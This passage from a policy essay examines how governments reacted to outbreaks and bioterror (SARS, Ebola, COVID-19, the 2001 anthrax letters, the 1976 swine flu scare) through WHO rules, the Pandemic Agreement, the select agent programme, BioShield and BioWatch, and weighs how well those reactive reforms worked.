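The sceptic can fairly reject the special priority that Bostrom gives to these risks. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion future lives, and reasons that even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing them outweighs almost any ordinary good. If humanity would recover, those lives are not at stake in the same way, and preventing a biological catastrophe has to compete for money with treating malaria and heart disease. Outright bans become harder to justify, since a government that allowed a risky line of research could survive its mistake and correct it, though only after terrible harm. The case for preparedness weakens much less, because hospitals, vaccines and surveillance are useful in any outbreak large enough to need them, whether or not a society could have recovered without them.

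## After SARS, Ebola and COVID-19: rules written in response to outbreaks

SARS in 2003, Ebola in West Africa from 2014 and COVID-19 from 2020 each led governments to change the international rules on disease. They negotiated mostly at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. Conditions were favourable for reactive governance because societies survived all three outbreaks and could study what had gone wrong.

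### SARS and the Regulations of 2005

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. The Chinese authorities did not report it to WHO until February 2003, but the delay did not violate international law. The International Health Regulations, the main binding rules on the spread of disease, were based on a 1951 text and required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

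Officials already knew about this gap. In 1995, after cholera in Peru and plague in India, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, had asked for a revision. The revision was still unfinished eight years later, when SARS spread, and governments then completed it in two years.

The new Regulations dropped the list of diseases. A government must now assess any unusual outbreak, whatever its cause, and notify WHO within 24 hours if it may endanger other countries. WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", a formal alarm that comes with advice to governments.

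The Regulations also required every country to have, by 2012, the laboratories, trained staff and reporting systems needed to catch outbreaks early. This preparedness requirement was the least successful part of the Regulations. By 2014 only about a third of countries had reported to WHO that they met it. WHO could not penalise the others, and the Regulations provided no money for countries that could not afford the work.

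### Ebola, new money and CEPI

Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the countries that had not built this capacity. Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. WHO had cut its budget for emergencies roughly in half after the financial crisis, and it did not declare an international emergency until August. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

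A promising Ebola vaccine existed before the epidemic began. Canadian government scientists had shown by 2005 that it protected monkeys, but companies saw little profit in a vaccine for a rare disease of poor countries, and trials in people did not start until late 2014. A 2015 trial in Guinea found that the vaccine worked very well, but by then the epidemic was almost over.

Governments and donors responded mainly with money. In 2015 WHO's members set up a contingency fund so the agency could start spending on an outbreak within about a day, without first appealing to donors. An expert review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had recommended such a fund four years earlier. The World Bank created a kind of pandemic insurance, financed partly by bonds whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met certain conditions.

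The most ambitious new body was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum launched it in January 2017 with $460 million. Its founders were reacting to Ebola, but they used it to prepare for other diseases. CEPI funds vaccines that the market would not produce, and its first targets were Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a relative of SARS. It also funds ways of making vaccines quickly against pathogens that nobody has identified yet.

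### COVID-19 and the amended Regulations

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from online reports on 31 December 2019, and used its power under the 2005 Regulations to ask China for confirmation. It could not send investigators without China's consent. When its emergency committee first met in January, members disagreed about whether to declare an emergency, and some objected that the rules allowed no intermediate level of alert. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March.

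Reform started in January 2022, when WHO's Executive Board urged members to consider changing the International Health Regulations, while world leaders called for a separate treaty, according to *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024). The World Health Assembly adopted the changes on 1 June 2024. They add a second, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a contagious disease that requires a coordinated international response and either is spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. Because high risk is enough, WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before the damage occurs. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* also lists a mechanism for coordinating the money that countries need to build basic capacity.

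Amendments to the Regulations take effect without ratification. They bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, in this case 19 July 2025, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). A few other countries also rejected them.

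### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

The World Health Assembly adopted a treaty called the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Each country that joins must make plans to prevent and detect pandemics (WHO, 2025). The plans must cover, among other things, diseases that pass from animals to people, routine vaccination, infection control in hospitals and laboratory safety. Countries must also train and protect health workers, strengthen the agencies that approve medicines, and periodically check how ready they are.

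Most of these duties come with a qualification, such as "subject to the availability of resources", so a government that did little could still argue that it had complied. Under one of the firmer duties, governments must have policies on attaching conditions to public research funding that would help people in poorer countries get the resulting vaccines and drugs during an emergency.

The most specific commitment responds to rich countries buying up the early COVID-19 vaccines. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as they were produced. According to WHO's text, manufacturers would donate at least half of that share, or 10% of production, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. Manufacturers made about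 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part, WHO would have had about 2.2 billion doses to distribute that year. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had delivered about 1 billion by mid-January 2022.

Poorer countries also wanted the means to make vaccines themselves. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that the last dispute to be settled was whether companies or governments should have to share the technology, and that negotiators still hadn't resolved it after working for more than 24 hours without a break. The final text promotes transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken", so no company or government is required to share its technology.

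The Agreement sets no level of spending. A future body will review how countries carry it out, but must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. Two countries in a dispute go to arbitration only if both agree. One clause states that the Agreement gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans, contrary to opponents' claims.

The Agreement is mainly about natural outbreaks and sharing the means of ending them, and it covers accidents and attacks only briefly. Laboratory safety is one item in a long list, and the only reference to deliberate release is the preamble's mention of the treaty banning biological weapons. The Agreement does not restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous. It also does not require countries to admit outside investigators, even though the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.

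### The unfinished annex

The Agreement does not yet bind anyone, because countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences to develop tests and vaccines, and the countries where outbreaks start want something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled that dispute in 2011 with a framework that covers only influenza, and the annex is supposed to do the same for other pathogens with pandemic potential.

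Developing countries want every manufacturer that uses the system to sign a standard, binding contract. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that the European Union opposes this, and that its chief negotiator has criticised it as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

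The Africa Group has proposed a "federated model", in which countries or regional centres would control samples and data. A manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the centre and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Pakistan's answer to the objection that companies can get sequences elsewhere: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access".

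The dispute is about bargaining power. A company has little reason to sign a contract promising vaccines in return for a sequence that anyone can download from an open database. But requiring a contract for access might delay scientists by days or weeks at the start of an outbreak, when delay does the most harm. Signing the contracts in advance would reduce that problem, which is a good reason to finish the annex before the next pandemic.

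Negotiators were supposed to finish by the Assembly of May 2026. On 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and the Assembly extended the talks. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that by September delegates had discussed but still had not agreed on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part.

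In November the Brazilian co-chair reported substantial progress on both access and benefits. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 had still produced no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March, and aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027. The treaty will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. If a pandemic begins before then, the 2025 resolution urges governments to follow the relevant parts voluntarily.

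### The United States leaves WHO

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. In the order, he blamed the agency for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from member states, and complained that the United States paid too much. The order also ended American participation in the negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. Trump had started the same process in 2020, but President Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office.

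The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and the agency cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Other members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%, which made up only part of the loss. The US departure also weakens the Agreement before it takes effect. Many of the companies that would make vaccines in a pandemic are American, and the treaty will not oblige the US government to encourage them to take part.

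The withdrawal was a response to COVID-19, and it shows that an incident can get the public's attention without producing agreement about what went wrong. Most governments concluded from the pandemic that WHO needed more money and clearer rules, while the American government concluded that it should stop paying for the agency.

### How long the rules took

The counts in the table start from the month when WHO issued its first global alert about SARS, announced the Ebola outbreak or learned of the cases in Wuhan. The dates for the Regulations come from the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*.

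| Outbreak | Response | In effect | Delay | Use in later outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised Regulations | June 2007 | 4 years 3 months | Used in the 2009 influenza pandemic |
| Ebola, March 2014 | WHO contingency fund | May 2015 | 1 year 2 months | Used against Ebola in Congo, 2018 |
| Ebola, March 2014 | CEPI | January 2017 | 2 years 10 months | Funded COVID-19 vaccines from January 2020 |
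| Ebola, March 2014 | World Bank insurance | July 2017 | 3 years 4 months | Paid for COVID-19 in April 2020, then closed |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | Amended Regulations | September 2025 | 5 years 9 months | Too late for the mpox emergencies of 2022 and 2024 |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | Pandemic Agreement | Not before May 2027 | More than 7 years | Too late for the same emergencies |

Funds and coalitions started sooner than rules. CEPI needed only a few willing founders, while the Regulations and the Agreement needed consensus among more than 190 countries. Countries must also ratify the Agreement. WHO's first treaty, on tobacco control, needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. If the Pandemic Agreement took as long after the adoption of an annex in May 2027, it would enter into force in early 2029, more than nine years after the outbreak in Wuhan.

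WHO declared eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2024, or about one every two years. At that rate, two or three more will usually occur before a reform that takes nearly six years is finished. Most emergencies are much smaller than COVID-19, so facing one without the reform need not be a disaster, but nobody knows in advance which emergency will be the large one.

Some reforms were in place when they were needed but did little. The World Bank's insurance paid nothing for the Congolese Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them died outside Congo to meet its conditions. It paid $196 million for COVID-19, eleven weeks after WHO had declared an emergency. The 2005 Regulations discourage border restrictions that go further than the evidence supports, but dozens of governments imposed them during the West African Ebola epidemic and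 almost all did in 2020.

Other preparations had lapsed. After SARS, which hit Toronto hard, the Canadian province of Ontario stockpiled some 55 million protective masks, but by 2017 most of its emergency supplies had expired. The White House set up an office for global health security after the West African Ebola epidemic and dissolved it in 2018, moving its staff to other teams. Several research groups had started work on SARS vaccines, but funders lost interest once the disease disappeared, and none was ready for large trials when a related virus appeared in 2019.

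### Panic and neglect

Global health officials describe a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens the public, and governments spend heavily and promise reform. As the fear fades, other problems compete for the money, and successful preparation makes the spending harder to justify because nothing seems to happen. Supplies expire and trained people move to other jobs, so some of the same gaps remain when the next outbreak begins.

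Elections may explain part of it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how American voters responded to federal spending on natural disasters, using data on 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with the relief and preparedness money it had received in the previous three years, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

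Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

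Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. Counties that had received 1% more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, counted as the three years before an election, so that reduction was worth $49.4 million. Since 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Including savings in later cycles, the total is about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4% annual interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value a year.

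The study's estimate of $15 saved per dollar spent has a margin of error that runs from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list might be worth less. The data do not cover epidemics, so a dollar spent on disease surveillance may not save $15.

Voters also rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. This complicates the claim that they are short-sighted, because they may simply like receiving money. That preference would be no better for pandemic preparedness, which consists almost entirely of things people share, such as laboratories and vaccine factories.

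In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about prevention. In two large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. They also preferred prevention to relief and said they would reward candidates for it. They supported preventing public health disasters as well as natural ones, and did so before COVID-19 became a public concern. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which suggests that respondents were not just giving the answers that sounded best.

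Both studies can be right, because election results show whether spending moved votes, and voters cannot reward spending they never hear about. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators underestimated how much their constituents cared about prevention. A politician who expects no reward has little reason to publicise a new flood barrier or laboratory, so voters remain unaware of it. If lack of publicity is the cause, governments could weaken the cycle by making preparedness more visible, for example by publishing the results of regular readiness tests. If voters are indifferent, preparedness needs protection from yearly budget decisions, for example through a fund with its own guaranteed income.

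### What reaction achieved

Some progress lasts from one outbreak to the next. When a new influenza virus appeared in 2009, governments reported it under the revised Regulations, and WHO declared an emergency within days. In Congo from 2018, health workers gave more than 300,000 people the Ebola vaccine that had been tested in Guinea. CEPI began funding COVID-19 vaccines on 23 January 2020, a week before WHO declared an emergency, and Oxford University built its vaccine on the MERS work that CEPI had supported.

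South Korea benefited within five years from a legal change it made after a smaller outbreak. MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and hospitals struggled to test patients fast enough. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved the first COVID-19 test in early February 2020, when the country had fewer than 30 known cases.

Some of this knowledge could not have come from foresight. Before 2003, doctors knew coronaviruses mainly as a cause of colds, and few planners would have ranked them among the top threats. Scientists could not show that the Ebola vaccine protected people until they could test it among people at risk of infection. But the reforms that governments adopted fastest were often ones that experts had worked out before an outbreak persuaded governments to act. Negotiators had been revising the Regulations since 1995,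 and the contingency fund had been proposed in 2011.

Experience with one outbreak could also mislead officials in the next. People with SARS were most infectious after they became visibly ill, so health workers could stop the disease by finding and isolating patients. Many officials at first expected the same of COVID-19, but people often passed it on before they had symptoms, so measures aimed only at the sick missed much of its spread.

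## After the 2001 anthrax letters: controls built around one attack

In September and October 2001, someone in Princeton, New Jersey, mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people fell ill and five died, two of them postal workers in Washington. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and a sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

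The government had received plenty of warnings about bioterrorism. Al Mauroni, a Pentagon analyst at the time, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (2026) that panels and reports had multiplied since the mid-1990s, after the Aum Shinrikyo cult's failed attempt at an anthrax weapon. Officials had set up a stockpile of medicines and begun training emergency workers in 120 cities. But the FBI had no real ability to trace a germ to its source, and the Environmental Protection Agency had no procedure for cleaning a contaminated public building. Mauroni argues that Congress and the executive branch didn't care enough to fill these gaps until somebody attacked.

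### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man, former Army researcher Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him $5.8 million. By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of anthrax at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, kept by Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines. Prosecutors also pointed to Ivins's unusual night hours in the laboratory before the mailings, and to his long obsession with a student sorority that had an office near the Princeton postbox. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no jury heard the evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

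The genetic evidence was weaker than prosecutors had suggested. It rested on four distinctive mutations found in both the letters and Ivins's flask. A review described in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) found the match consistent with the FBI's account. But the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, a possibility the FBI had not properly explored. According to PBS Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014), an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check this, but the bureau never ran them.

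The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, added in *Anthrax* (2014) that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results. One of the genetic tests had a false negative rate of 43%, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. It missed its target in almost half the samples that contained it, so a negative result did little to rule out another laboratory as the source. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work helped link Ivins to the letters, said she would have voted to acquit him, according to ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*. The FBI replied that the science was only one part of its case, and neither official review took a position on Ivins's guilt.

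The dispute has limited importance for policy because both sides accept that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories kept for research and which nobody has recorded in a natural outbreak since 1981. The sender therefore almost certainly obtained them from a laboratory, and may well have worked in one. But Congress passed its main laws between 2001 and 2004, when investigators still couldn't tell whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or a lone American. Congress thus acted without the knowledge of what went wrong that governments are supposed to gain by waiting for an incident.

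### The select agent programme

*Charting a New Course for Biosafety in a Changing World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces American controls on dangerous pathogens to two scares in the mid-1990s. Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, and an American microbiologist linked to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection. Congress responded in 1996 by restricting who could acquire dangerous pathogens, but a laboratory that already had anthrax still faced no nationwide rules on keeping or using it.

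After the letters, Congress extended the controls to possession and use, creating what is now the Federal Select Agent Program. It covers "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list. Anyone who wants to work with them must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant inspectors. The FBI checks the staff's backgrounds. The laboratory must have plans to prevent theft, protect its workers from infection and respond to accidents, and inspectors visit before approving it. Registration lasts three years, and inspectors also make unannounced visits during that time. Some experiments on select agents also need approval from senior officials.

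The fullest assessment is *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which studied the programme as a possible model for regulating AI. By 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten of roughly 300 institutions, and some applicants had never passed the first inspection. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments. The report concludes that the programme has probably made Americans safer.

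That seems right, although the evidence is indirect. A suspension shows that a laboratory broke the rules, but it doesn't show that an accident or theft would have followed. The experts Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed were three former CDC officials with long experience of the programme, who might be expected to think well of it. Some scientists complain that the rules have held back useful biodefence research, but the evidence for this is limited and mixed.

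The original programme probably would not have stopped Ivins, if he was the sender. Its background checks look for problems such as criminal convictions and links to terrorism, and Ivins was an established government scientist with permission to handle anthrax. In 2012, eleven years after the attack, the programme addressed the danger of a trusted insider. It created a top tier of especially dangerous agents and began requiring laboratories to keep assessing whether the people who handle those agents are suitable.

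### What a list can and cannot control

Under a list-based control, officials first judge which agents are dangerous. An inspector then checks whether a laboratory holds a listed agent and, if it does, whether the laboratory has met each requirement. The inspector does not have to reassess how dangerous the agent is.

This has advantages when the danger is well understood, as it is with anthrax. Laboratories know what the law requires, inspectors need less expertise, and a checklist can catch steps that even well-trained people forget.

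The same feature makes a list slow to cover new pathogens. The SARS virus spread around the world in 2003, but the United States did not add it to its list until 2012. Engineered pathogens are harder still to list, because someone could create one that no official has assessed. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that such pathogens pose the largest catastrophic risks and that the programme is poorly suited to them.

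Controls on who holds existing stocks of a virus do nothing to stop someone from synthesizing it, and this problem was visible when Congress was writing the rules. Koblentz, in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, recalls that scientists announced in 2002 that they had built a poliovirus from scratch, which raised the prospect that others could eventually make more complex viruses without obtaining a sample. Screening of DNA orders later developed to fill part of the gap.

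The main alternative is to regulate by risk. Canada requires a licence for potentially dangerous pathogen research even when the pathogen is new. The applicant must assess what could go wrong and plan for it, from the design of the research to the use of its results. Canada also keeps a list of known dangerous pathogens and regulates them more strictly. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this combination, but they acknowledge that informed experts will disagree about the risk from a pathogen that does not yet exist, and a laboratory inspection can't settle that disagreement. Proposals to make the American programme more risk-based have not succeeded, and the reasons remain unclear.

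Anderson-Samways and Acharya found no evidence that the programme tries to anticipate new risks, which they consider a major failing. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the programme does have two pre-emptive controls. Its list includes dozens of agents that nobody has ever used to attack Americans, and its limits on hazardous experiments apply before anyone is hurt. However, it has no way of looking for risks beyond that list.

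### Project BioShield

Companies have little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine, because there may never be another attack and the government is almost the only customer. Congress tried to create a market in 2004 with Project BioShield, which had $5.6 billion for ten years. The program allowed the government to promise to buy vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures that were still years from approval.

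The first big purchase, an $877.5 million contract with the California company VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine, failed. The government cancelled it when, as ProPublica reports, the company could not produce the required 25 million doses within two years. Because payment depended mainly on delivery, the government lost more time than money. But that condition also made such contracts unattractive to companies, which had to finance years of development before they earned anything. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help pay for development before delivery.

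BioShield eventually filled much of the gap it was meant to fill. The national stockpile acquired newer treatments for anthrax, an antitoxin for botulism and a safer smallpox vaccine. Most of the early purchases were for anthrax and smallpox, and nobody has had to use them against an attack.

The smallpox vaccine proved useful anyway because it also protects against mpox, a related disease that spread internationally in 2022. By then, however, most of the roughly 20 million doses bought by the United States had expired, and only a few thousand were ready for immediate use. A guaranteed purchase can lead to a new vaccine, but maintaining a stockpile requires continued funding to replace expired doses.

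### BioWatch

BioWatch, which began in 2003, is a network of air samplers in more than 30 American cities. Workers take the filters to laboratories, which test them for a handful of biological agents. The aim is to detect an attack before people become ill, while antibiotics can still save most of them. Defense Daily's *DHS Counter WMD Chief Plans To Replace BioWatch With Nationwide Sensor Network* reports that the authorities take about a day to learn of a possible release.

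The system has cost about $80 million a year and has never detected an attack. Between 2003 and 2014 it produced 149 positive results, roughly one a month, all apparently from organisms that occur naturally in the environment. Predictably, almost every alarm for a very rare event will be false, even if the tests are hardly ever wrong, because there are so many samples and so few attacks. City officials then have to decide whether to frighten millions of people over a signal that has always been harmless before.

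The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs BioWatch, has repeatedly failed to replace it. DHS cancelled an automated successor (Defense Daily, *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch*) and later paused another replacement program (Defense Daily, *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*). In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026), Mauroni blames both Congress, for refusing to fund improvements, and the department, for failing to make the case for them. Nobody wanted to close BioWatch either, because whoever did would be blamed if an attack came that it might have caught. Mauroni rejects the New York Times's suggestion that an outdated BioWatch leaves the country vulnerable, since air sensors are only a small part of the country's preparations.

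In 2026 Congress broke up the DHS office responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction and spread its work across the department. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, considers some of the transfers sensible but expects the work to lose influence without a senior official in charge. The president's 2027 budget request would keep BioWatch running and put a new office for such programmes in the department's cybersecurity agency, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence technology.

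DHS now accepts that looking for known agents is not enough. In November it named eight finalists in a competition for software that could recognise unfamiliar biological threats in environmental samples (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026). The prizes total nearly $1 million, which is less than BioWatch costs in a week.

### More laboratories and more people with access

Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002 and stayed in the billions. Much of the new research money went to civilian scientists (Warmbrod 2023, *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*). The number of high-containment laboratories registered to work with select agents grew from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, and by then nearly 15,000 people had clearance to handle the agents. Nobody knows how many had access before 2001, because the government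 did not keep count.

If the anthrax came from an insider at a biodefence laboratory, a response that created many more insiders looks perverse. If each laboratory carries the same risk of an accident or theft, going from 415 laboratories to 1,362 more than triples the total risk. The new rules would have had to cut the risk at each laboratory by about 70% to keep the total the same. Better locks and inspections may have achieved that, but no one has shown that they did.

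Accidents partly support the objection. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax labelled as dead to scores of laboratories in the United States and abroad. Dugway was registered under the select agent programme, but inspections had not caught the mistake. Nobody fell ill, but if the agent had been contagious, one infected worker might have started an outbreak.

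The absence of another anthrax attack since 2001 is weak evidence that the controls work. If insiders attacked once every 25 years on average, about 37% of 25-year periods would pass without an attack. The controls also may not explain the lack of attacks by outsiders. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, observes that terrorists after September 11 experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality, so they may have lacked the ability to do worse.

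Defenders of the expansion can reply that it built capacity the country later needed. BARDA, created to repair BioShield, helped pay for several COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, including Moderna's. Scientists studied the new coronavirus in containment laboratories that the government had funded after the anthrax letters. The attack also led to microbial forensics, the science of tracing a germ to its source, which could help investigators after a future accident or attack.

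This is a good defence of part of the spending. But funding vaccine trials and factories does not require thousands of people to handle anthrax, and the government could have built BARDA without most of the new select agent laboratories. Some containment laboratories were clearly useful in 2020, but agencies funded and built them without a common plan, so the government never really considered whether the country needed three times as many.

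### Learning from a disease that does not spread

Anthrax was an unusual threat to build defences around. The disease is not contagious in practice, so the outbreak ended once investigators had found the letters and doctors had treated everyone who might have breathed in spores. Effective antibiotics already existed. Nearly all the victims were connected to the post or to a building that had received a letter, so investigators could work out who was at risk.

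Some of the response closely followed the details of the attack. The government began irradiating mail to federal offices in Washington, for example, and Mauroni remembers letters reaching the Pentagon weeks late. The designers of BioWatch were more imaginative and planned for a much larger release over a city, but they still pictured an airborne attack on a particular place. An epidemic that starts with an infected traveller produces no cloud for an air sensor to detect, and by the time doctors recognise the disease, the people who need attention may be in several countries.

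Fear of smallpox also led the government to buy vaccine and begin vaccinating health workers in 2003. But smallpox, like anthrax, was a known disease with an existing vaccine. COVID-19, which later killed more than a million Americans, was caused by a new respiratory virus, and the select agent list, the anthrax stockpile and the air samplers were almost no help against it.

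## Vaccinating for epidemics that did not come: 1976 and 2003

Twice within thirty years the US government began vaccinating large numbers of people against an epidemic that never arrived. In 1976 officials feared a new influenza virus, and in 2003 a smallpox attack. Both programmes were false alarms, meaning costly action against a threat that does not arrive, and both made some healthy people seriously ill. Officials were not necessarily wrong to start them.

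### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. Most of the sick soldiers had that winter's ordinary influenza, but laboratories found a swine influenza virus, related to the virus of 1918, in samples from five men, one of whom had died. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that 13 soldiers fell ill with it, including the man who died, and estimates from blood tests that it infected between 142 and 230 recruits. The virus disappeared from the camp in February, and nobody isolated it elsewhere in the area.

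In March 1976 officials knew only that no further cases had been found. They had good reasons to worry, because the virus had passed between people and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. They also had a bad reason, which was that many specialists believed influenza pandemics came about every eleven years. The last two had been in 1957 and 1968. Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory in 1976, later reported finding no such pattern in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006). The gaps between the four recognised pandemics since 1890 were 28, 39 and 11 years.

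The outbreak also looked like an opportunity to have vaccine ready in time. American pandemic planning had until then been mostly reactive, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, and vaccine had always come too late. This time there were several months before the next influenza season.

### From a small chance to a million deaths

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg to write an official history of what happened next. *The Swine Flu Affair* reconstructs the decision from interviews and government files. It reports that when the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though nobody gave a number in the meeting. Nobody expected a literal repeat of 1918, since doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed influenza,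 and the swine virus had been mild when it last circulated among people in the 1920s, though no one could promise that it would be mild again.

Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza, and noted near the top that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918–19. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews seems to have doubled the 1918 toll to allow for a larger population, and left out the uncertainty. He also handed out copies of a new book about the 1918 pandemic, including one to President Gerald Ford.

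The advisers had been guessing at the chance that the virus would spread, which is separate from how deadly it would be. If the chance of spread was 2%, and the chance that a spreading virus would be as deadly as the 1918 flu was also 2%, then the chance of a pandemic that deadly was one in 2,500.

Sencer's later account is hard to reconcile with the memo. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) maintains that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up.

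Still, calmer language might not have changed the outcome. When Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, an official answered "unknown". Mathews took this to mean above zero, and thought no politician could tell voters afterward that a 2% or 5% chance hadn't been worth the money.

### One decision instead of three

The government had to decide whether to have the vaccine made, whether to buy it, and whether to inject it into people. Only the first decision was urgent. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for months. The decision to buy was closely tied to the first, because companies were unlikely to make so much vaccine without a guaranteed buyer. The decision to inject could wait until at least summer, but Sencer's memo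 put all three under the same two-week deadline and called the situation "go or no go".

The CDC's main reason for combining the decisions was speed. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to develop immunity, but influenza can cause illness within days of exposure. Air travellers could also spread it across the country before clinics were ready. Officials also dreaded having to explain why the vaccine had stayed in a refrigerator while people died. At the White House, the deputy budget director saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice.

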